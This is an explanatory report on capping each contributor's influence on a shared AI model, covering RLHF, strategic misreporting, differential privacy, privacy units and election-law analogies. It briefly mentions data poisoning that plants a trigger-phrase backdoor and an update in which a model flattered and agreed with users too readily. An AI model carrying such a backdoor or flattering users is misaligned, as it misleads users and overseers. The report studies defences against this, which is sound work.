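# Capping each person's influence on a shared AI model to reduce the gain from misreporting

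## What it means to cap one person's influence on a shared model

An influence cap is a guaranteed limit on how far one person's reports can change a shared AI model. The reports may be ratings of a chatbot's answers, choices between two answers, text typed on a phone, or replies to a public consultation. The people who make them are called contributors, or raters when they judge a model's outputs. A shared model is a single system whose behaviour depends on all the reports and which serves everybody, including people who disagree about how it should behave.

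That disagreement gives contributors a reason to misreport, that is, to report something other than their true preference or data in order to pull the model their way. An influence cap weakens this incentive by limiting how far one person's report can move the model, and therefore how much that person can gain by misreporting. The idea predates chatbots. It combines mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules for collective decisions among people with private information and their own interests, with differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to limit what a published result can reveal about any one person.

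### How reports reach the model

Human feedback enters a generative AI system at several points. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) lists the creation and labelling of training data, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), reinforcement learning, and interaction and evaluation after release.

Researchers have studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) more closely than the other routes. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer then fits a reward model, a function r that scores every response, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices. The usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ at σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the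 scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if y scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

When raters disagree, a reward model must still represent them all with one score per response, so fitting the scores amounts to taking a vote. Halpern and colleagues state a theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the fitted reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

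The last training step can also magnify small differences. In the idealised solution, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(βg), where g is the gap between their scores and β is the strength of the optimisation. At β = 20, an extra 0.1 in the gap multiplies the odds by about 7.4. So a rater whose effect on the scores is capped can still have a large effect on the assistant.

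Ordinary users also contribute, often without thinking of it as a vote. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, may have played a part. This could have happened without anyone lying, but it is good evidence that users' clicks can affect a model's behaviour. Users of a keyboard app can contribute through the text they type. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes how SwiftKey trains its word-prediction models on this text, using differential privacy in recent versions.

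Public consultation gives participants less direct influence on a model. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to contested prompts. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. After internal review, it adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested, deferred others and set others aside. Because staff used their judgement to decide which changes to make, no formula gives one participant's influence.

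A later project from the same company did have a formula. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. They weighted each criterion by its mean rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore has a weight of 10, almost the same as a criterion that seventeen people rated 5 on average. Hitzig and colleagues filtered out unusable criteria, and they use the scores to diagnose models, not to train them. Still, a sensible-looking formula gave single participants a good deal of influence, which a designer might not notice without calculating it.

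### Why a person might misreport

A rater who understands how ratings shape a model's behaviour can sometimes gain by rating dishonestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under one published method of learning from diverse raters, a single rater can move the final policy almost arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. In the paper's example, this rater disagrees strongly with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature of the responses that no one, including the rater, actually cares about. This is a theoretical worst case, and raters in practice may know too little about the training to find such a strategy.

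People can also misreport for reasons other than steering the model. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers paid crowd workers who distort their feedback to earn more or to gain influence over later rounds.

People also give answers that don't match any stable preference, without any strategic intent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two datasets in which dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This inconsistency is noise, though systematic, and shouldn't be counted as lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish the two by defining an honest rater as one who chooses, with some randomness, according to their true preferences, and a strategic rater as one who chooses according to invented preferences.

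### One hundred people and a caution level

Hitzig and colleagues list caution versus helpfulness among the trade-offs that people weigh when they judge responses. Suppose a developer asks 100 people how cautious an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 (it answers nearly everything) to 1 (it declines every doubtful request). Seventy want 0.2 and thirty want 0.9. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 0.41 and the median is 0.2.

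Let the developer use the mean. One of the seventy, who finds 0.41 too cautious, reports 0 instead of 0.2. The mean falls by 0.2/100 = 0.002, to 0.408. The lie worked, but it bought very little. (If all seventy lie, of course, the shifts add up.)

The gain from misreporting was so small partly because 99 other people also reported, and partly because the scale stops at 0. If the form accepted any number, the same person could enter −20.8 and bring the mean to exactly 0.2. A plain average over unlimited inputs does not cap anyone's influence, however many people take part.

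### Mechanisms, utility and truthfulness

*Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) uses "mechanism" to mean a rule that takes everyone's reports and returns an outcome, possibly using randomness. Utility measures how much a person likes an outcome, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For the caution level, a natural choice is 1 minus the distance between the chosen level and the person's ideal. The contributor who wants a level of 0.2 then gets a utility of 0.79 from the mean of honest reports and 0.792 after lying.

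A mechanism is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The mean is not, as the lie just showed. Approximate truthfulness is the weaker property that misreporting never raises a person's expected utility by more than some amount γ. Write M for the mechanism, t for a person's true preference, t′ for any other report, r for everyone else's reports and u for the person's utility. Then M is approximately truthful with gain γ if, for every person and every choice of t, t′ and r,

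E[u(M(t, r))] ≥ E[u(M(t′, r))] − γ.

When γ = 0, approximate truthfulness is the same as strategyproofness. (Many papers write ε instead of γ, but this report uses γ to avoid confusion with the ε of differential privacy.) On the caution scale from 0 to 1, changing one report shifts the mean of 100 reports by at most 0.01. A person's utility changes by no more than the level does, so the mean is approximately truthful with γ = 0.01.

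That last step relied on the mild assumption that small movements in the caution level make little difference to what people want. Without an assumption like this, limiting a person's influence on an internal quantity doesn't limit their gain from lying. Suppose the assistant discusses drug doses only when its caution level is below 0.41, and one of the seventy people cares about nothing else. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is exactly 0.41 and that person gets utility 0. If they report 0 instead, the level falls to 0.408 and their utility rises to 1, which is the largest possible gain even though their influence on the level is as small as before.

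### Why exact truthfulness is rarely available

A designer would prefer γ = 0, but a theorem from the 1970s by the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite explains why that is hard to get. The theorem applies to any voting rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, provided that at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking. Every such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets his or her favourite among the possible winners, or a rule under which somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting.

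The Borda count shows how a rater can gain by misreporting. Suppose three raters rank four answers, and each ranking gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from top to bottom. The first rater's true order is A, B, C, D, and the other two both have C, B, D, A. If everyone ranks honestly, C wins with 7 points to B's 6. If the first rater instead submits B, A, D, C, then B gets 7 points and C gets 6, so the first rater's second choice wins instead of their third. Reward models rank responses in a Borda-like way, so their raters have the same incentive to misreport, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly treats raters as voters with reasons to vote tactically.

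Each way around the theorem has a limitation. Majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two possible outcomes. The median is strategyproof when the options lie on a line and everyone wants the result as close as possible to their ideal point, as with the caution level. But a language model's behaviour consists of countless responses to countless prompts and seldom fits on one line. A random ballot, which draws one person's report and adopts it, is also strategyproof, because a report counts only when it is drawn. But it would have a 30% chance of setting the assistant to 0.9, against the wishes of seventy people. Payments can also reward honesty, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them often impractical. Pai and Roth (2013) write in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* that the set of exactly truthful mechanisms without money is "extremely limited".

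Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the theorem to RLHF. They show that with k raters and no further assumptions about their preferences, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best attainable average utility, which is one per cent for 100 raters. This is again a worst-case result, but it makes a small positive γ look preferable to full strategyproofness.

### Little influence, little to gain

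McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, proposed the general principle that participants have only a limited incentive to lie if each has only a limited effect on the outcome. They measured that effect using differential privacy, a definition created for another purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

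Let x and x′ be two complete lists of reports that differ in one person's entry. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Changing one person's report changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. This limit applies to both increases and decreases because x and x′ can be swapped. For small ε, the factor is close to 1 + ε. At ε = 0.1, if there is a 20% chance that the caution level falls below 0.41, changing one report can raise that chance to at most 22.1% or lower it to no less than 18.1%. At ε = 0, no report has any effect, so the model cannot learn from the reports.

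The definition applies to every set of outcomes, including those that matter to a person who cares only about drug doses. McSherry and Talwar's result therefore holds for any utility function. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and ε is small, a person can gain at most about ε by misreporting, because misreporting can change their expected utility by at most a factor of e^ε.

A mechanism must use randomness to meet the definition, unless it ignores the reports altogether. Without randomness, a person who can change the outcome raises the new outcome's probability from 0 to 1, and no multiple of 0 equals 1. The randomness must also make every outcome that one person could bring about possible without that person. The random ballot doesn't do this, because the only person to report 0.5 raises the probability of that level from zero to one per cent, which no ε allows.

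Pai and Roth point out a drawback of capping influence. If no report changes the outcome much, a truthful report is nearly the best one a person can give, but so is any other report. The cap therefore removes most of the incentive to lie without giving people a reason to be careful or honest.

### Self-interested and malicious contributors

The contributors discussed so far are self-interested. They want a model that suits them better, and someone who knows roughly what they want can predict which way they will skew their reports. A malicious contributor may want anything, such as an assistant that is useless to everyone or one that behaves perfectly until a certain phrase appears in a prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues place the two in separate lines of research. Mechanism design deals with strategic raters, while work on adversarial corruption assumes that an attacker controls some fraction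 of the samples. In some papers the attacker can only flip the recorded preferences, and in others it can also alter the compared responses.

Strategyproofness does little to protect against malice. A dictatorship is strategyproof, but a dictator who is a vandal can ruin the model. The random ballot gives one vandal among the 100 contributors a one per cent chance of setting the caution level to 1. The mean is not strategyproof, but under it a vandal who replaces one of the seventy can shift the level by at most 0.008. An influence cap works against both strategic and malicious contributors because it limits the effect of a report, whatever the motive.

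The number γ is less informative for a malicious person. It compares gains on a scale where the best outcome counts as 1, but a saboteur may care far more about one rare behaviour than about anything else. In that case, the probability of that behaviour matters more. With ε = 0.1, one report can raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 1.1 in a million, provided the saboteur controls only one entry in the list.

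## Choosing what the cap applies to: a comparison, a rater or an organisation

Differential privacy compares two lists of reports that differ in one entry, and the designer has to decide what counts as an entry. In the caution-level example, each person reported one number, so an entry was everything that person submitted. But a rater of a language model may judge thousands of pairs of responses. An entry could then be one comparison, everything one rater submitted, or everything that came from one company. Researchers call the chosen entry the privacy unit, and an influence cap applies to each such unit. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) defines the privacy unit as the entity being protected, which might be a single event, all of one user's events in a day, a person or a household.

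### Why a cap per comparison does not cap a rater

Suppose a training method is ε-differentially private with a single comparison as the unit, and a rater who made k comparisons misreports all of them. Start from the honest list x₀ and change the rater's answers one at a time, which gives lists x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₖ. Each step changes one entry, so each step can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Chaining the steps gives

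Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(xₖ) ∈ S].

By the group rule, a rater who supplies k comparisons has an ε k times that of a single comparison. With ε = 0.01 per comparison, one false answer can change any probability by only about 1%. But a rater with 500 comparisons has an ε of 5, so their false answers together could multiply a probability by up to e^5, or about 148. If honesty gives that rater an expected utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee doesn't rule out any gain, even a rise to 1.

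Most private training methods satisfy a slightly weaker definition, written (ε, δ), which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The group rule increases δ too. Using the same chain, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) show in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* that k changes turn δ into δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). For the rater with 500 comparisons, a δ of one in a million becomes about 1.5%.

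Zhao and colleagues, like many who work on private training, define ε by adding or removing an entry. A misreport replaces an entry, which amounts to a removal and an addition, so the bound on its effect uses 2ε instead of ε.

### What label-only and prompt-level units leave out

Some guarantees cover even less than a whole comparison. Label-only privacy protects the rater's verdict and treats the prompt and the two responses as fixed and public. The usual method, randomised response, keeps each verdict with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise (*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, 2025), so at ε = 1 about 27% of verdicts are reversed before training starts. Protecting only the verdict is reasonable when a developer hands out the prompts and every rater must answer. It doesn't cap the influence contributors gain by writing their own prompts, as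 chatbot users do, or by choosing which comparisons to skip.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) covers the prompt, the responses and the preference together, which closes the first gap, but only for one comparison at a time. Zhao and colleagues state that their unit is "a prompt, not a person". They train a model on problems with checkable answers and sample eight responses to each problem. They then clip the combined update from all eight, which means scaling it down to a fixed limit. If they had clipped each response separately, one prompt could have moved the sum eight times as far. Their main runs use ε = 8 per prompt, so somebody who supplied ten prompts would have an ε of 80.

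Work on preference data often still caps the influence of each comparison rather than each rater. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results close to those of ordinary training on comparisons, but its guarantee is per record, and it leaves user-level privacy to future work. Claims of user-level privacy also need checking. One expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) described companies claiming it when they mean device-level privacy, which counts a person with a phone and a laptop as two people.

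### Ten busy raters

Suppose a developer collects comparisons from 1,000 raters. Ten of them label 5,000 pairs each and the other 990 label 50 each. The ten supply 50,000 of the 99,500 comparisons, or about half. At ε = 0.01 per comparison, each of the ten has a total ε of 50, while each of the others has 0.5.

The simplest remedy is for the developer to keep at most 50 comparisons per rater, chosen at random. The ten then supply 500 out of 50,000, or 1%, and no rater has an ε above 0.5, but the developer has to discard 49,500 comparisons.

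The loss of accuracy depends on why raters give different answers. If they all hold the same view and differ only through random mistakes, the developer has thrown away half the information. If they hold different views, the number of people matters more than the number of comparisons, so half the data can give a better estimate of what the group wants than all of it. The usual measure of how many equally weighted people a weighted average represents is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is about 39 for the full dataset, because ten people supply so many of the comparisons, and 1,000 after the cap.

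Dropping data can also bias what remains, which *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) calls truncation bias. If the ten busy raters handled most of the medical prompts, the cap removes a larger share of medical prompts than of other prompts. The alternative is to keep up to K records per person and add K times as much noise.

The developer can weight each rater equally, without discarding any comparisons, by averaging each rater's answers first and then averaging across raters. Each rater then counts for a thousandth of the result. In this example, that is barely more accurate than dropping the excess comparisons. A busy rater's own average becomes very precise, but noise in the other 990 averages dominates, so the result is about as precise as a plain average of 50,500 comparisons. Someone who submits one comparison also counts as much as someone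 who submits 50, so one careless click can carry a lot of weight. A small weight reliably caps a rater's influence only when the result is an average of bounded numbers. In reward-model training, one odd comparison could change the model a great deal at full weight, and a thousandth of that change may still be large.

Clipping each rater's summed update deals with that problem. The developer adds up the changes to the model that a rater's comparisons would produce and scales down the total if it exceeds a limit. If the developer clipped each comparison separately instead, a rater who made 5,000 comparisons could still move the model by up to 5,000 times the limit. Totals below the limit stay as they are, so a single careless click has little effect. The loss of accuracy comes from scaling down the totals of raters whose comparisons all push the model in the same direction, since those totals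 are the largest. Training must also process the data rater by rater.

### Experiments with caps per user

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared dropping the excess with clipping per user in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a small language model, the 125-million-parameter GPT-2, on 240,173 emails from the Enron corporation and treated each sender as a user. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without noise, raising the cap from 2 emails per sender to 10 lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 19.5, because the model saw more varied text. At ε = 1, a cap of 5 did best, because each extra email per sender also required more noise.

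With both methods well tuned, clipping per user won narrowly, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 33.5 at ε = 1 and 28.3 against 28.5 at ε = 8. These differences are tiny next to the cost of the guarantee itself, which pushed perplexity from about 19 to at least 28. (Clipping here applied to the average of a user's sampled updates instead of their sum, as it did in the other experiments on user-level training described below.)

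Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, ran a much larger comparison of clipping per user and dropping the excess. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on nearly 136 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and separately on news articles. Both methods got the same amount of computation. On Stack Overflow, clipping per user did at least as well as dropping the excess in every setting, and both methods beat the model without fine-tuning. The news results are less settled, because the 2024 paper found that clipping per user did especially well when privacy was strict, while Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, their summary of a later version, list strict privacy among the cases where it lost.

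Charles and colleagues also made dropping the excess more practical. Under the general group rule, with δ held fixed, a user's ε grew exponentially with the number of examples allowed. Their calculation, tailored to this kind of training, gives nearly linear growth. They found that a cap close to the median number of examples per user worked well across privacy levels and computing budgets. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) suggests the same starting point. For the 1,000 raters above, the median rule gives the cap of 50. The reported ε values come from a calculation that assumes random sampling, but the experiments shuffled the data. Charles and colleagues say nobody should use this shortcut to claim a guarantee for real private data.

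Neither team trained on preferences. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) did in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, and they treated all of one rater's verdicts as a single unit. They first showed that randomised response works badly here, because keeping the total for a rater with m verdicts at ε leaves only ε/m for each verdict. At ε = 3, the method flips about 5% of verdicts if each rater gives one, but 48.5% if each gives fifty, which makes the verdicts almost random. In their analysis the error grows with the square root of m, so the model gets worse as raters give more verdicts. But Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *Learning with User-Level Privacy* that, for several learning problems, the error added by privacy can shrink as 1/√m.

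Zhang and colleagues' own method, AUP-RLHF, averages the updates from each rater's comparisons and checks whether most of these averages lie close together. If they do, it removes outliers and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread. If they don't, it halts. One test trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 comparisons from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4 then compared its summaries with those the model wrote before preference training. At ε = 3, the new summaries won 39% of the time, so the training had made them worse. At ε = 8 they won 63% of the time, but that guarantee lets one rater multiply the probability of an outcome by up to nearly 3,000, so it barely limits a rater's influence.

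The method may also be unsuitable for raters who disagree. Chua and colleagues calculated that, in most settings, the same outlier-removal technique reduces noise only if the spread between users is less than a tenth of the clipping limit. In their emails and book summaries, the spread was about equal to the limit. Zhang and colleagues measured lower noise on the Reddit data at ε = 3 (0.46 against 1.18 for ordinary clipping per user, at 50 comparisons each), but the advantage disappeared at ε = 1 (2.43 against 2.40). Every user in their tests had the same number of comparisons, so the tests don't show how the method handles raters who submit many more than others.

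### When an organisation should be the unit

A cap per rater assumes that raters decide for themselves what to report, but many work for a data vendor or another employer. Suppose one vendor employs 200 of the 1,000 raters and tells them to mark down any answer that recommends a rival of its biggest client. With an ε of 0.5 per rater, the vendor's raters have a combined ε of 100.

The cap should apply to the vendor as a whole if the vendor writes the rating instructions, pays raters according to its own checks or could alter answers before delivering them. If it only handles payroll and the raters judge independently, a cap per rater is enough. A later section covers the separate problem of people who coordinate without a common employer. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) discusses the same choice for business databases, where the unit could be the company, its employees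 or both, and warns that a poor choice can leave a "superficial nominal guarantee" that hides real weaknesses.

A developer can cap raters and vendors at once by counting each comparison towards both the rater's limit and the vendor's. With limits of 50 per rater and 2,000 per vendor, the vendor's 200 raters have up to 10,000 eligible comparisons, of which the developer keeps at most 2,000. Choosing which records to keep gets complicated when they have many overlapping owners. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which owners propose records in rounds and a record is admitted only if all its owners agree, so that no owner's limit is exceeded. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, Mckenna and colleagues, 2025) studies how to train models on data selected under such limits.

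A strict cap loses more of the raters' preferences when the units are larger, because there are fewer of them. If five vendors supply all the data, noise that hides the effect of any one vendor will also hide most of what the raters wanted. The developer can limit each vendor's share of the data, but each will still have a substantial effect on the model. In their news experiment, Charles and colleagues treated each web domain as a user, which is close to making the publisher the unit. They had 8,759 domains, but did their main privacy calculations as if there were ten times as many.

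A developer can often spot a wrong unit by counting how much each person contributed. In the Enron data the median sender wrote 2 emails, the mean was 13.2 and the busiest sender wrote 5,049. At ε = 0.01 per email, the median sender has an ε of 0.02 and the busiest has about 50. A mean so far above the median is a sign that a cap per record will treat people very unequally. The developer should repeat the count for accounts, raters and employers, because contributions can be even at one level and uneven at the next. If 1,000 raters each made 50 comparisons, a cap per rater seems to hold everyone to 0.1% of the data, but a firm that employs 600 of them supplies 60%.

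## How much influence each person should get: equal votes and contribution limits

In the example of the 1,000 raters, the limit of 50 comparisons per rater was based on how many most of them had supplied. The mathematics of influence caps doesn't determine the right number. A developer could choose 5 or 500, and each choice would shift influence from some people to others, so the size of the cap is a political decision. American law handles the same problem in two ways, by giving voters equal weight and by letting political donors give different amounts up to a ceiling.

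### One person, one vote

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), voters from Jefferson County, Alabama, challenged the state's legislative seats, which were still based on the 1900 census. Jefferson County, with 634,864 people, and Lowndes County, with 15,417, each elected one state senator, so each Lowndes resident had about 41 times as much representation. In each house, about a quarter of the population could elect a majority. The Court required Alabama to make the districts for both houses as nearly equal in population as practicable. It allowed small departures for reasons such as giving political subdivisions a voice, but not to favour an economic interest or a large area.

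The majority reasoned that the right to vote belongs to individuals and that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres". Districts of unequal population have the same effect as a law that counts some citizens' votes two, five or ten times, which few people would accept.

This reasoning applies quite well to raters. A developer who counts every comparison equally gives someone with 5,000 comparisons a hundred times the weight of someone with 50. Few developers would defend a written rule that gave some people a hundred votes, but a training set can have that effect without anyone intending it.

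An influence cap doesn't guarantee equal weight, because it only sets a maximum. With a limit of 50 comparisons, a rater who makes five still has a tenth of the weight of one who makes 50. Under equal weighting, each person's influence depends on how many people take part. In the average of caution levels from 0 to 1, one person can move the result by at most 0.01 if 100 people take part and 0.0001 if 10,000 do. A developer who weights everyone equally therefore sets the cap by deciding how many people to admit.

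Equal weights also don't correct for differences in turnout. Alabama had to equalise the number of people in each district, not the number who voted. If a developer invites 500 people from cities and 500 from the countryside, and 400 city dwellers but only 200 rural residents reply, city dwellers have two-thirds of the influence. Counting each rural reply twice would restore the balance between the groups, but individuals would no longer have equal votes.

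Equal votes do not give people equal control over what gets rated. If a developer shows raters only cautious answers, no rater can choose a blunt one, even though all their ratings count equally. Whoever selects the prompts and candidate responses may influence the model more than any rater, and a cap on ratings does not limit that influence.

Equal votes also ignore how much people care. Justice John Harlan raised a related objection in his *Reynolds v. Sims* dissent, excerpted by the National Constitution Center. He mainly argued that the Constitution left states free to choose any democratic method of apportionment. But he added that people are not ciphers, and that legislators represent them by speaking for their economic, social and political interests, many of which depend on where they live. A developer faces a similar question when a medical answer is rated by both a nurse who looks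 up drug doses every day and a person who never asks about medicine. The developer could give the nurse more weight because she has more at stake, but someone would then have to decide whose stakes count.

### Limits on political donations

People can show how much they care by spending money, and US law limits this only in part. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld a law's $1,000 limit on what a person could give a candidate per election, but struck down its $1,000 limit on what a person could spend independently each year to promote or oppose a particular candidate.

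The Court reasoned that a contribution expresses support without explaining it, and that a larger contribution communicates little more than a smaller one. A limit on spending restricts speech directly. The limit before the Court would have made it a crime to place a quarter-page advertisement in a major newspaper. The Court also thought that large contributions could buy favours. It considered spending that was not arranged with the candidate less likely to do so, because that spending may be of little use to the campaign.

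Part of this reasoning supports influence caps. The justices were willing to assume that most large donors want nothing improper in return, but they accepted a limit on everyone because suspect donations are hard to pick out. A developer who can't tell which raters are lying has the same reason to cap every rater's influence. The Court also left the amount of the limit to Congress, agreeing with the lower court that judges have "no scalpel" for choosing between a $1,000 ceiling and a $2,000 one.

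The Court also rejected equal influence as a reason to limit spending, and called restricting some people's speech to enhance the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". For AI, equal influence is one of the main reasons to cap raters, and the concern about corruption doesn't apply because a model can't owe anyone a favour. But the First Amendment restrains government, and a company that gives a rating less weight doesn't stop the rater from speaking. So *Buckley* is not an argument against influence caps, though it is a poor precedent for using them to make people's influence equal.

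The 1974 law also limited each donor to $25,000 a year across all candidates and committees. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Buckley* but struck down its successor in *McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (2014). By then, according to the Court, a donor could give at most $48,600 to federal candidates and $74,600 to parties and other committees over two years. The FEC notes that the ruling left the limits per recipient in place, including $2,600 per election to a candidate. A donor who gave each candidate $5,200, for a primary and a general election, could have supported only nine candidates under the $48,600 limit. Without that limit, the same donor could support 400 candidates with $2.08 million.

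A limit per comparison doesn't cap a rater's total influence, just as a limit per candidate doesn't cap a donor's total contributions. The same problem arises when a developer collects ratings every month or trains several models. Even with a cap on each round, a person who takes part in every round can build up influence unless another limit covers all the rounds together.

The current federal contribution limits are $3,500 per election to a candidate ($7,000 for a primary and a general election combined) and $44,300 a year to a national party committee, according to the law firm Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Parties also faced limits on spending coordinated with their candidates. CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026) lists the 2026 limits as $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and $130,600 to $4 million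 for a Senate candidate.

On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down the limits on coordinated party spending. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the majority recognised only one legitimate reason for restricting campaign money, preventing the exchange of contributions for official action or the appearance of it. The majority thought three other rules would stop donors from using parties to get around the limit on gifts to candidates: the limit itself, public disclosure, and a rule that counts money a donor directs to a candidate through a party as a gift to that candidate. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) confirms that individuals' limits are unchanged. But a donor who has given a candidate $7,000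 can still give the party $44,300, and the party can now spend any amount together with that candidate.

### Whether capped donors use other channels

In *Buckley*, the U.S. Supreme Court predicted, without offering data, that people who wanted to give more than the limit would spend the excess on their own political expression, so the total money available would not fall. Later events are consistent with this prediction. Since 2010, donors have been able to give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that campaign independently of candidates. In the 2024 election, Elon Musk put more than $250 million into outside groups supporting Donald Trump, when he could give a candidate only $3,300 per election.

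This example shows that a cap on one channel doesn't necessarily limit a person's total influence. It doesn't show that the cap caused the outside spending, because nobody knows what Musk would have given directly without a limit, and court rulings had made outside spending more attractive. There is also no evidence yet of how donors have responded to the 2026 decision. Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), writing for a law firm in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect parties to become more appealing to donors and super PACs to remain popular.

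A rater who has reached the limit could still influence the shared model by opening a second account, clicking thumbs-down as an ordinary user, or publishing text that a developer later collects for training. A developer who wants to cap each person's total influence has to count contributions through all these routes together where it can identify the person, and otherwise admit that the cap covers only one route.

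### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and colleagues developed, lets people buy votes with credits instead of giving everyone equal influence. Casting v votes on one question costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last. If each vote is worth w credits to someone, they should choose v to maximise wv − v², which gives v = w/2. Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes, assuming that people place the same value on a credit and see the same chance that a vote will affect the result.

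Suppose the 100 people in the caution example must choose between a level of 0.2, which seventy want, and 0.9, which thirty want. Each person gets 100 credits to spread over this question and several others. The thirty care only about caution, so each spends all 100 credits on it and casts ten votes. The seventy care less, and each spends 16 credits on four votes. The 0.9 level wins by 300 votes to 280, although 0.2 would win an ordinary vote by 70 to 30. If each credit counted as one vote, the thirty would win by 3,000 to 1,120. The quadratic rule still gives strong preferences extra weight, but much less than that.

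The rule is not strategyproof, because how a person should spend their credits depends partly on what they expect others to do. If the seventy expected a close result, for example, each could buy a fifth vote for another 9 credits, and they would win by 350 to 300.

The budget also works as a cap, since nobody can cast more than ten votes on a question. If people paid in money, there would be no cap, and at a dollar per credit a million dollars would buy 1,000 votes. Each extra vote takes more credits than the last, but people can get around this by opening more accounts. Four accounts with 100 credits each can cast 40 votes, while one account with 400 credits can cast only 20. Quadratic voting therefore depends on identity checks at least as much as equal voting does.

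Asking people how strongly they feel without making them give something up for a stronger answer leaves out the part of the rule that discourages exaggeration. In the CoVal project, for example, rating one criterion highly didn't limit how highly a participant could rate another.

### Voting rights in AI projects

Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project came close to equal voting in Collective Constitutional AI (2023). They asked roughly 1,000 American adults which principles a chatbot should follow, selecting participants to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used the online platform Polis to agree or disagree with short statements, and they could add their own. This gave them some control over the agenda, which raters seldom have.

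Each vote counted once, but some votes had more influence than others. Polis groups people by how they vote, and the organisers favoured statements with support in every group. They scored each statement by roughly multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 90% of a group of 700 agree with one statement, but only 30% of a group of 300 do. That statement scores 0.27, while one with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks higher, even though fewer people agree with it overall. This scoring protects a minority but makes votes unequal. When both groups agree at the same rate, one vote in the smaller group moves the score about 2.3 times as far as one in the larger group.

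Anthropic kept the final decision, as OpenAI did in its collective alignment project. Its researchers removed some statements, merged others, rewrote the results as principles and trained a small research model on them. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

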